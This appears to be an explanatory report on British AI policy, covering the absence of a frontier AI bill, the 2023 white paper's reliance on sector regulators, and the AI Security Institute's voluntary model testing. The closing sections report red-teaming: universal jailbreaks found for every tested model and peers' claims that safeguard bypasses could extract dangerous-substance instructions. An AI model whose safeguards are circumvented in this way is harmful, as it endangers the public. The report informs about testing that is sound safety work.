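# The United Kingdom's approach to AI regulation and its delayed frontier AI bill

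## How Britain makes AI policy and who is in charge

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Regulators of medicines, finance, data protection and online services apply their existing powers to AI in their own fields, and the courts apply older law on matters such as copyright. No law is specific to the most capable models, known as frontier models, but a government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests them for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. It does this with the consent of the companies that build them, in some cases before the public can use the models. In an interview for *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, said that sector laws on things like medical devices and financial services might apply, as might sweeping emergency legislation such as the Civil Contingencies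 Act 2004. Beyond those he saw "nothing framed specifically at frontier models".

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a handful of companies build them. Most of the difficulty in regulating these models comes from their range of uses. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by its ability to serve many purposes instead of one. A medicines regulator can judge a program that reads X-rays, but it is much less clear who should judge a model that writes software, answers medical questions and carries out errands online.

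Because testing depends on the companies' consent, the government also has to keep asking for access. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) reported several weeks of work with the AI companies and the US government to "retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. He confirmed that AISI was evaluating the newest ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He could not cite a legal right to do so, and the Commons committee counts the lack of statutory powers over model access among the main gaps in the British system. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that, as of 2 December 2026, the government still put international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law and hoped to get that agreement through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group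 of large economies.

### How a policy becomes law

A minister who wants a new law often starts with a white paper, a non-binding government document that sets out policy and sometimes planned laws. The next public sign of a planned law is the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament and lists the bills the government intends to introduce. Ministers can still drop bills on that list or introduce others.

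A bill can start in either House of Parliament. After a formal first reading, members debate the bill's principle at second reading, a committee examines the text clause by clause, the House considers further amendments at report stage, and members hold a final vote at third reading. The other House repeats the process, and the two Houses send amendments back and forth until they agree on a text. If they can't agree, the elected Commons can pass most bills without the unelected Lords after a delay of about a year. The bill becomes an Act when it receives Royal Assent. Labour's 2024 majority was large enough that the government can expect to get its bills through the Commons, so Britain has no AI Act mostly because ministers have chosen not to introduce a bill.

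New rules can also become law as amendments to a bill on a related subject. In his October statement, Narayan said he was considering amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, to strengthen it against AI-driven cyber attacks and loss of control. Loss of control refers to incidents in which an operator can no longer monitor, direct or stop an AI system.

Many Acts leave the detail to secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers the Act gives them and which Parliament can reject but hardly ever amend. That would help with frontier AI, because the set of "most capable" models changes within months and ministers could update a threshold without a new Act. But Parliament would be voting for duties whose scope a minister could later widen or narrow.

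Any MP or peer outside the government can introduce a private member's bill, but the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, and few such bills pass without its support. They are usually used to force a debate and to show ministers what a detailed law might look like.

Select committees, which are cross-party groups of members, scrutinise policy but do not make law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examines the spending, administration and policy of the department with the same name. Committees take evidence, publish recommendations and expect the government to reply, though it may reject what they recommend. In September 2026 the committee, still using its earlier name, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The chairs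 of the select committees together form the Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister. Andy Burnham argued there on 30 November 2026 that nations must agree on a principle of human control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

### Growth and skills first, 2017 to 2021

British AI policy began as industrial policy. In 2017 Theresa May's Conservative government asked Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then head of the AI company BenevolentTech, how the country could grow its AI industry. Because the question was about growth, most of the 18 recommendations in their review, *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, concerned people, data and research. They included industry-funded master's courses, more doctoral places, "data trusts" through which organisations could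 share data on agreed terms, and a national role for the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre in London. The recommendation closest to regulation was that the data protection regulator and the Turing Institute write a framework for explaining decisions made with AI.

The AI Sector Deal of April 2018, an agreement between government and industry, funded much of what the review recommended. It was worth nearly £1 billion, with money from the state, companies and universities. A new Office for AI, shared between the business and culture departments, was responsible for carrying it out, and an AI Council of outside experts advised on it. Hall told a parliamentary committee that she joined the council, which lasted until 2023, as a result of the review.

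The government gave responsibility for ethics to a separate body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which it announced in the 2017 Budget and set up in 2018. The centre advised ministers on the risks of data-driven technology and on gaps in the rules. It could publish reviews, such as its 2020 review of bias in algorithmic decisions, but it could not give orders to companies or regulators. Ministers said in 2018 that they planned to put the centre on a statutory footing, but they never did, and in 2024 they renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

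This order of priorities was defensible. A House of Lords committee on AI concluded in April 2018 that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage and that existing sector regulators were better placed to act. This suited the technology of the time, because an AI product normally did one job, such as scoring loan applications or reading scans, and some regulator already knew that job. The same reasoning is harder to apply to a model that does all of these jobs, but such products reached the general public only with ChatGPT in late 2022.

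Boris Johnson's government published the National AI Strategy in September 2021, five months after the European Commission had proposed the EU AI Act. It was a ten-year plan in three parts: investment in skills, data and computing; the spread of AI through the economy; and governance, which now had its own heading. The strategy mostly set out options for choosing between sector rules and AI-specific ones. Ministers could remove existing burdens, keep the sector approach, or add cross-sector principles or rules, and they promised to decide in a white paper. The white paper, published in March 2023, gave existing regulators five principles to apply, without a new law to back them.

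### Three governments and one department

By then Rishi Sunak was prime minister and had set up a new department for the subject, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in February 2023. The Institute for Government, a think tank, said at the time that it combined parts of the old business and culture departments. Sunak wanted to make Britain a science and technology "superpower" by 2030. AI was a small part of DSIT's budget. Of the £13.9 billion it had in 2025–26, about £8.8 billion went to the national research funder and £2.7 billion to European Union programmes, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT's likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). That left about £2.4 billion for everything else. AI nonetheless took up more and more of its ministers' attention.

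Labour won the July 2024 election under Keir Starmer, who had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. His government repeatedly delayed the bill. Starmer kept DSIT and enlarged it by moving in the Government Digital Service, which builds and runs online public services. Peter Kyle and then Liz Kendall led the department.

Burnham, also Labour, replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT on his first day. The idea of abolishing it came from inside the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government, according to people who spoke to City AM for *'Phenomenal waste of time'*. Kendall and the science minister, Lord Vallance, both left the government, Times Higher Education reported in *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'*. Narayan, previously a junior minister, stayed on and was promoted to attend Cabinet, though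 without full Cabinet rank.

### Who holds AI policy now

In a fact sheet of 22 July, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, ministers moved AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI to the Cabinet Office. Within it they created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and inside that office an AI Taskforce. A letter in September from the three cabinet ministers who had inherited DSIT's work filled in more of the division, which Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. Put together, the published allocations look like this:

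| Body | Who leads it | AI and related responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with the Cabinet Office | Louise Haigh, First Secretary of State | AI strategy, AISI, use of AI in the Civil Service |
| AI Taskforce, inside that office | Lord Vallance as chair, with Narayan | Direction and delivery of the AI strategy |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Jonathan Reynolds | AI growth, investment and infrastructure; semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics |
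| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Lisa Nandy | Online safety, cyber security, digital skills, the Government Digital Service, the data protection regulator |
| Prime minister's office and Treasury, jointly | Shared | AI Economics Institute |

Narayan works across the business department and the prime minister's office. Under the UK government's July announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Narayan leads the Taskforce and Vallance chairs it. Vallance reports to the prime minister, while the Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant. By October, however, Narayan was describing the Taskforce as reporting directly to the prime minister.

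The Taskforce's stated remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, which is similar to the aims of the 2017 review. Its security focus became clearer on 23 September, when the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung had become both Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute and the Taskforce's security adviser (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

Neither July document assigns AI regulation, or a future frontier AI bill, to anyone by name. The Cabinet Office seems to lead, since it issued Narayan's October statement on AI risks, but other departments are involved too. The statement suggested changes to a cyber security bill, and cyber security policy now belongs to Nandy's department. According to one account quoted by Ball (2026) in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, the business department oversees frontier technologies.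 The body that tests frontier models is in the centre of government.

### The dispute over the break-up

Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Starmer on AI, called the abolition "a big mistake" when the press first reported the plan. Times Higher Education reported his argument that this was a critical moment for technology's role in the economy and security, and that a reorganisation would tie up the officials needed for the work. Ian Hogarth, the chair of AISI, also objected to the disruption and said reorganisations usually cause about a year of distraction. Both men had a stake in the old arrangement, since DSIT funded Hogarth's institute and Clifford chairs ARIA, a public research funding agency that Hogarth listed among the department's achievements. Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, later asked the government what assessment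 it had made before letting Clifford remain ARIA's chair while taking a senior role at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models are at issue.

But people without his interests made the same argument. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Heloise Dunlop accepted that DSIT had at first struggled for influence in Whitehall, but argued that it had just got through its early difficulties. Restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and the minister for AI would now be supported by two departments, neither of which would contain the Government Digital Service or its AI team. Onwurah warned of fragmentation and overloaded departments, and wrote to all three secretaries of state for details, as reported in Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*.

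The government replied that technology is no longer a separate sector. In a statement that Ball quotes, Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, called technology and innovation the foundation of all future industry, culture and public services. On that view, they belong in the departments responsible for those areas. For AI in particular, ministers pointed to its new seat at the Cabinet table and to the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, a small unit with direct access to the prime minister. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the Vaccine Taskforce had one job and an obvious measure of success, while the AI Taskforce has to promote AI across the whole state from the same office that houses the institute examining its dangers.

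Clifford's complaint about time was still at least partly right. More than seven weeks after the abolition, ministers told Onwurah's committee that they had still not settled where a small number of policy areas would go. They expected to finish by the end of September, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). But the disruption did not stop AISI, the part of the system that deals most directly with frontier AI, which was testing new models again by October at the latest. The break-up also does not explain why there is no frontier AI law. For two years after Labour promised one, DSIT was intact and had a secretary of state in the Cabinet, but it did not introduce a bill.

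## The 2023 white paper and its reliance on existing regulators

Without a bill, Britain's nearest thing to a general framework for AI is still *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published on 29 March 2023 under Rishi Sunak's government. It was partly a response to companies, which had told officials that AI fell under a patchwork of laws and that regulators sometimes made conflicting demands. The white paper illustrates the problem with a fictional insurer, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, whose pricing algorithm could come under data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law all at once. Ministers wanted to clear up this confusion without a new statute or a new regulator. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that legislating too early would risk placing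 undue burdens on businesses.

### Regulating uses, with a loose definition of AI

The white paper describes AI by two characteristics that make it awkward to regulate, rather than giving a legal definition. The first is adaptivity. An AI system learns patterns in its training data that people often can't discern, which can make its results hard to explain. The second is autonomy. Some systems make decisions without a human's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the results. A customer service chatbot has both, since it learned its answers from huge datasets and gives them with little supervision.

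Each regulator was to work out its own version of this description for its own field, and DSIT promised only to watch for versions that diverged. Ministers could leave the description loose because they were not attaching any duties to the word "AI". The loose wording also fits AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, even though hardly anyone was selling them in early 2023. But anyone who wants to impose a legal duty on AI developers still has the difficult job of deciding which systems it should cover.

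The white paper's other basic choice was to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery poses little risk, even in a power station, so DSIT saw no reason to class all AI in critical infrastructure as high risk. A chatbot that handles returns for an online clothes shop needs less scrutiny than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. DSIT also wanted regulators to consider what would be lost by not using AI where it would help. Because the rules would apply to uses, most of the responsibility would fall on whoever deployed a system, a consequence that received less attention at the time.

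### What the five principles ask of regulators

The first of the five principles is "safety, security and robustness", which means that AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life cycle. Each regulator should assess how likely AI is to threaten safety in its sector, and may require companies to test their systems regularly. The second, "appropriate transparency and explainability", means that the people concerned can find out when a system is in use and how it reaches its decisions, in as much detail as the risk warrants. Regulators might ask companies to supply this information, for example on product labels. DSIT accepted that nobody can yet explain the workings of some systems in terms people would understand.

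Under the "fairness" principle, AI systems should not discriminate unfairly, undermine legal rights or create unfair market outcomes, and regulators should define fairness for their own fields. "Accountability and governance" requires clear lines of responsibility throughout the supply chain. Regulators have to work out which company is responsible for what, and may ask for records of key decisions, impact assessments or audits. The last principle, "contestability and redress", is that people should be able to challenge a harmful decision. DSIT expected regulators to explain the existing ways of doing so and to encourage companies to offer informal ones, but it created no new rights or routes to compensation.

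The principles can conflict, and DSIT left regulators to resolve those conflicts. For example, to check whether an algorithm treats ethnic groups equally, a company may need data on ethnicity that privacy law encourages it not to collect. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that sometimes the more a company minimises its data, the more bias it creates (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026).

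### Why the principles bind nobody

The principles have no legal force, so a regulator cannot fine a company for breaching the fairness principle, only for breaching a law that the regulator already enforces. Some regulators also told DSIT that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles. This mattered because a public body can only do what its powers allow.

As a second stage, DSIT expected to place regulators under a duty to have due regard to the principles, after a trial period and "when parliamentary time allows". British law already contains a duty of this kind, the public sector equality duty, which the courts have read as requiring public bodies to think seriously about equality before they decide, while leaving the decision to them. A regulator under the AI duty would have had to show that it had considered each principle, but could still have concluded that its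 sector needed no action. The duty would have given hesitant regulators a legal basis for acting, but no new powers to inspect or punish. People affected could have taken a regulator to court for ignoring the principles altogether.

DSIT said it would drop the proposed duty to have regard to the five principles if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked. No government has introduced the duty since, so no law requires regulators to consider the principles when they deal with an AI product. Many regulators have, however, had a legal duty since 2017 to have regard to economic growth, which also applies to their work on AI.

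The white paper also proposed a set of central functions inside government. Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look out for new ones, and check whether regulators were interpreting the principles consistently. They would also identify regulators whose remit, powers or skills were inadequate. This work was important because each regulator watches its own field, so only central government could be expected to notice a harm that fell outside all of them.

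### The 2024 response and the regulators' strategies

The government replied to its consultation in February 2024 with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It kept the principles voluntary and gave regulators £10 million to build up their AI skills and tools. Split evenly among the 13 regulators that published AI strategies that spring, the money would have come to about £770,000 each. The government also promised a steering committee, a consultation on the risk register and a review of gaps in regulators' powers. In *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law, found "very little movement" from the original proposals and a regulatory architecture still being built.

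Ministers conceded one point in the response, that every country would ultimately need some mandatory measures. They made a case for binding requirements on the few developers of frontier models.

At the same time they asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. Each was to describe the AI risks in its sector, its response to them, whether it had the skills it needed and its plans for the next year. The 13 that replied, listed in the UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024), ranged from the Bank of England to the exams regulator, Ofqual. Lawyers who read the strategies found wide variation in how far regulators had engaged with AI, according to Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence UK Regulatory Outlook May 2024* (2024). The financial regulators were among the more active, but even they looked unlikely to introduce specific AI rules in the near future,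 according to Kerr-Shaw and Adams's *UK Regulators Publish Approaches to AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2024).

The government relied on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) for questions that fell under more than one regulator. The forum is a voluntary grouping of the ICO, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. In spring 2024 it opened a pilot AI and Digital Hub, which gave companies free informal advice on problems involving more than one of the four. The forum has no powers of its own, and the equality regulator is not a member, although Ofcom's Andrew Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the forum had run a one-off project with that regulator on fairness in AI.

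### What remains of the plan in 2026

Labour never dropped the white paper's reliance on existing regulators, but it changed what it wanted from them. Under Sunak, they were supposed to use their enforcement powers on AI. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 encouraged them to promote AI innovation in their sectors, a shift that the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* called notable. In a letter to regulators a year later, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, the cabinet ministers Kendall and Kyle (2026) described growth as a top priority. They sent the letter to 19 regulators and asked each to publish a plan, according to an answer from Narayan in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

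The central search for gaps seems to have fared worst. In February 2026, three years after the white paper, the AI minister, Narayan, appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in a session published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Onwurah, attending as a guest, asked him about an analysis of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee had requested in 2023. He answered that he had not seen a single analysis of that kind. He said the government looked for gaps one harm at a time and had found one in online safety law, which did not cover every AI chatbot. Ministers were already seeking powers to close it. But he couldn't say whether regulators outside his own department had reviewed their gaps, which the central functions had been set up to find out.

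### A worked example: software that screens job applications

The white paper describes a second invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists candidates from their application forms. A retailer might license such a tool to rank 5,000 applications for 50 jobs, and reject everyone below a certain score without anyone reading their forms.

No regulator has to approve the tool before the retailer switches it on. Malcolm and Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), both confirmed in February 2026 that their organisations had no power to approve such tools in advance. Data protection law does require the retailer to assess the risks of processing this kind of personal information, and to consult the ICO if a high risk remains that it can't reduce. But the retailer writes the assessment itself, so the ICO will normally hear about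 the tool only if the retailer concludes that such a risk remains.

Once the tool is running, data protection law requires the retailer to process applicants' data fairly and tell them how it uses the data. Further rules on automated decisions give applicants safeguards such as a right to ask for human intervention. Under the Equality Act 2010, the retailer is also liable if the scores put a group such as women or older people at a particular disadvantage that it can't justify, even if nobody intended this or another company wrote the software. Narayan said in his evidence that an employer's legal responsibilities were the same whether it used AI or an older statistical method.

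A rejected applicant can ask the retailer for her data, complain to the ICO or go to an employment tribunal. At the tribunal, she must produce facts from which it could infer discrimination before the retailer has to prove that there was none. This is hard because she can see her own rejection but not the pattern in the other 4,999 scores, and she may not know that software made the decision. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026), by a group of academics, proposes reversing the burden of proof for victims of algorithmic discrimination.

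Stephenson described a real case of this difficulty to the human rights committee. An Uber Eats driver could not log on to work because the company's facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. He had no obvious way to complain except going to court, and he could afford that only because the EHRC supported his case.

Regulators can also act without waiting for a complaint, though what they can demand differs a good deal:

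| Body | Law it applies | What it can demand or do | Main limit in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Data protection law | Documents, audits, and under new powers witness interviews and outside technical reports at the company's expense; it can order changes and impose fines | Covers personal data only; no veto before launch |
| EHRC | Equality Act | Evidence by formal notice, including the data behind a system; it can order an employer to stop discriminating or fund a claim | Small budget, so few cases |
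| Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, whose work the new Fair Work Agency was due to take over in April 2026 | Law on recruitment agencies | Agencies' records | Does not cover a retailer that does its own hiring |
| Employment tribunal | Equality Act | Disclosure of documents; compensation | Someone has to bring a claim |

The ICO has shown that the system can work. It audited several suppliers of AI recruitment tools directly, under general data protection law. In November 2024, it reported that some tools allowed recruiters to filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, while others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. However, the suppliers had agreed to the audits, and the worst companies are usually less likely to volunteer.

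No regulator is responsible for checking that a high score predicts good work. If the tool rejects people for arbitrary reasons that affect every group equally, the Equality Act does not apply, and only the general fairness requirement in data protection law might. Nor does anyone assess the combined effect of many employers using the same tool. If many retailers license it, all of them may reject the same person, even though each acted lawfully.

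The supplier also faces relatively little legal risk, because a discrimination claim is normally made against the employer. The supplier may itself rely on another company's foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many uses) to do the reading. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) concluded that the developers of AI systems had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use them. Those organisations often have less money and are in a worse position to spot the risks, and a retailer, for example, can stop using a biased model but can't retrain it. Their exposure to liability follows fairly directly from the decision in 2023 to regulate uses of AI.

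### Who pays for assurance

If regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, someone else has to check AI systems beforehand. The white paper relied on AI assurance for this, which covers audits, tests, certification and similar checks that give others a reason to trust a company's claims about its system.

Technical standards are supposed to give assurance something to measure against. DSIT suggested that Good AI Recruitment could use IEEE 7001, which sets out levels of transparency that an assessor can test, and ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report on bias. The report describes ways to measure and reduce bias but sets no pass mark, so a company cannot be certified against it. Companies can be certified under a later standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how they manage AI, so a certified supplier could still sell a biased tool. To help companies use technical standards,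 the government had already backed an AI Standards Hub, which launched in 2022 and offers a database of standards and training. The Alan Turing Institute leads it with Britain's national standards and measurement bodies.

In January 2025 DSIT added a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal and include training staff about attacks on AI, keeping track of models and data, and testing before release. Later that year ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, which is also voluntary. This will probably give the code more influence than it would have had as a purely British document, since international suppliers prefer to follow one standard everywhere.

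In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, DSIT acknowledged that the assurance market was weak. Buyers had no good way to tell a competent assessor from a poor one, too few people had the right skills, and developers did not always give assessors the information they needed. DSIT planned to convene professional bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as first steps towards certifying individual assessors. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It thought accrediting assurance companies would be premature because there were not yet enough agreed standards to judge them by.

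People still buy assurance. In late 2024 DSIT counted 524 companies selling it in the UK, though only 84 specialised in it. Many customers are large organisations that are legally liable for what their software does and have enough buying power to question suppliers. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reports that such organisations increasingly want evidence on security, model behaviour and data handling before they give an AI tool access to sensitive information. Suppliers who sell to them, or who export to countries with stricter rules, pay for that evidence.

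This works reasonably well for a bank, which can refuse to sign, but less well for a small employer that takes out a monthly subscription to a screening tool. Job applicants are not customers at all. Even a careful buyer tends to ask first about risks to itself, such as a data leak, and may give much lower priority to whether the tool turns away good candidates. The supplier also often chooses and pays its own assessor. Company audits involve the same conflict of interest, but the law requires most large companies to have one and regulates the auditors.

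In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) described AI verification, a related field, as a way to check claims about how AI systems have been developed and tested. It called this an important part of reducing serious risks and said details of government support would follow in the coming months.

### Gaps, powers and redress against flexibility

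The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, made the most systematic early criticism of the white paper in *Regulating AI in the UK*, published in July 2023. It argued that large parts of the economy had either no regulator able to apply the principles or one with only partial coverage. Its examples included recruitment, policing, education, and benefits and tax administration in central government.

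A later case supports this. Stephenson told the human rights committee that the tax authority had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the people had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come home over the Irish land border, where the data did not record their return. The tax authority was already subject to equality and data protection law, but unlike healthcare, which Stephenson described as well regulated, it had no regulator that routinely checked this kind of system.

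Regulators' resources differ just as sharply. Breeze said Ofcom employed about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The EHRC's entire annual budget has been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, apart from a small rise expected in 2026–27, and Stephenson said the freeze amounted to a 35% cut over ten years. She said the problem with biased AI was less a lack of powers than a lack of capacity. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review, but she said it never did so with the EHRC. At a committee hearing in October 2025, a witness had already complained that ministers had announced no plans to address significant gaps in regulators' capability and resources. Narayan has since pointed to a new AI capability fund for regulators. He also admitted that some existing routes to redress worked much better than others.

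Defenders of the white paper have a good argument against at least one proposed remedy, a single AI regulator. In a Lords debate in June 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Harper supported the white paper's principles and opposed such a regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). It would need to know about medicine, banking, exams and nuclear safety, or else depend on the regulators that do. Breeze made the point more cautiously, saying that if the government created a coordinating body, Ofcom would want that body to delegate to it in the areas Ofcom understands. The white paper's definition of AI has also needed no amendment in more than three years of very fast technical change, and few statutory definitions of AI could have lasted that long unchanged.

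Flexibility has not made the system quick, though. Stephenson noted that live facial recognition was first used in 2016 and that the government was only now looking at regulating it. Flexibility also does not explain why the duty to have due regard is missing, since DSIT designed that duty to preserve regulators' discretion. The need for flexibility is therefore a reason to avoid detailed rules and fixed categories, but a much weaker reason to leave the principles optional or to keep the EHRC's budget at its 2012 level.

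The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to go much further. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for an AI Act with duties at every stage of the supply chain, prior approval for some high-risk systems, and a single statutory body to oversee AI and receive people's concerns. The government has so far changed only its tone. A spokesperson told Business Quarter in September that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". The government's formal reply to the committee was due by 14 November. On 1 December the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), from campaigners and academics, complained to Burnham that the reply had still not appeared.

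## The AI Security Institute and voluntary testing of frontier models

The regulators in the white paper deal with AI once it is in use, and none was responsible for examining frontier models themselves. Sunak's government began building a body to do this within weeks of publishing the white paper, announcing £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. The taskforce was originally meant to build British capability in foundation models as much as to make them safe.

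Safety became the priority during the summer. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and in June he announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That month he also made Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had just argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing down the race to "God-like AI". The Taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce by September, when Hogarth gave evidence at the first session of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *Large language models* (2023).

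### Bletchley Park and the companies' promise

On 1 and 2 November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and agreed to work together to identify the risks.

On the second day, when China was not taking part, a smaller group of governments and the leading AI companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing frontier models before and after release. This was the most important promise for Britain, but the participants did not set a minimum level of access, a deadline for providing it or a penalty for refusing.

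Sunak turned the Taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented AI as an opportunity for growth, health and security. It gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced models, researching safety, and sharing information with other governments. The institute would not regulate companies or certify any model as safe.

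Within seven months of the promise, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, according to Rowe's summary of the report in *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name the companies that had refused.

### How a test works

AISI has no right to see a model, so it needs the developer's agreement before it can start a test. It signed general, legally non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. For each new model, it still has to settle with the developer when testers can start, how long they have and what they can see. Testers often have days or weeks before a launch.

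The access testers need depends on what they are testing. They usually send requests to a model running on the developer's computers, much as a paying customer would. But safeguards can hide what a model is capable of, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. AISI's cyber tests of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 were therefore run without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). To test the safeguards, AISI leaves them on and tries to break them, sometimes with inside information from the developer about how they work.

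AISI concentrates on a few severe risks. In *AI Security Institute*, a ministerial answer in the Lords, Lloyd (2025) listed them as cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and risks from autonomous systems. AISI's methods range from sets of expert questions to simulated attacks and experiments with human volunteers. *That Mythos moment what really happened and why it matters*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that AISI can compare new models with older ones because it has run the same cyber tests since 2023. Developers can compare their own models this way, but seldom their competitors'.

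The findings go to the developer and to the parts of government that need them. The public sees a selection, in AISI's publications and in the documents that companies release with their models. In January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models are being tested. Companies may share more if they know their failures will stay private, but Parliament then has no list of tested models to help it check whether they are keeping their promise.

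If AISI finds a danger, it can advise the developer to fix it, but the developer decides whether to do so. In an answer published on Parallel Parliament, Narayan told MPs in March 2026 that AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. He did not say how many they had left unfixed, which one would need to know to judge the system.

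On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the US commerce secretary ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly because of a disputed way round their safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes. In the Lords debate that followed, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before launch, including some that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". It isn't clear whether these included the weakness that concerned the US government. If the peer was right, AISI's testing worked but the British government could not act on the results, while the US government could stop the product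 in a day.

### What AISI has found

AISI's broadest set of results is its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which pooled two years of tests on more than 30 models. Models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over a tenth of the time in early 2024. In AISI's biology tests, novices who could use a language model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus.

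The results on safeguards were somewhat more encouraging. AISI's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. They found one for every system they tested, but finding one took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The increase is real progress against casual misuse, but it is much less reassuring about a determined group that can spend a week on an attack.

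The cyber figures were out of date by the following spring. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The evaluation used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

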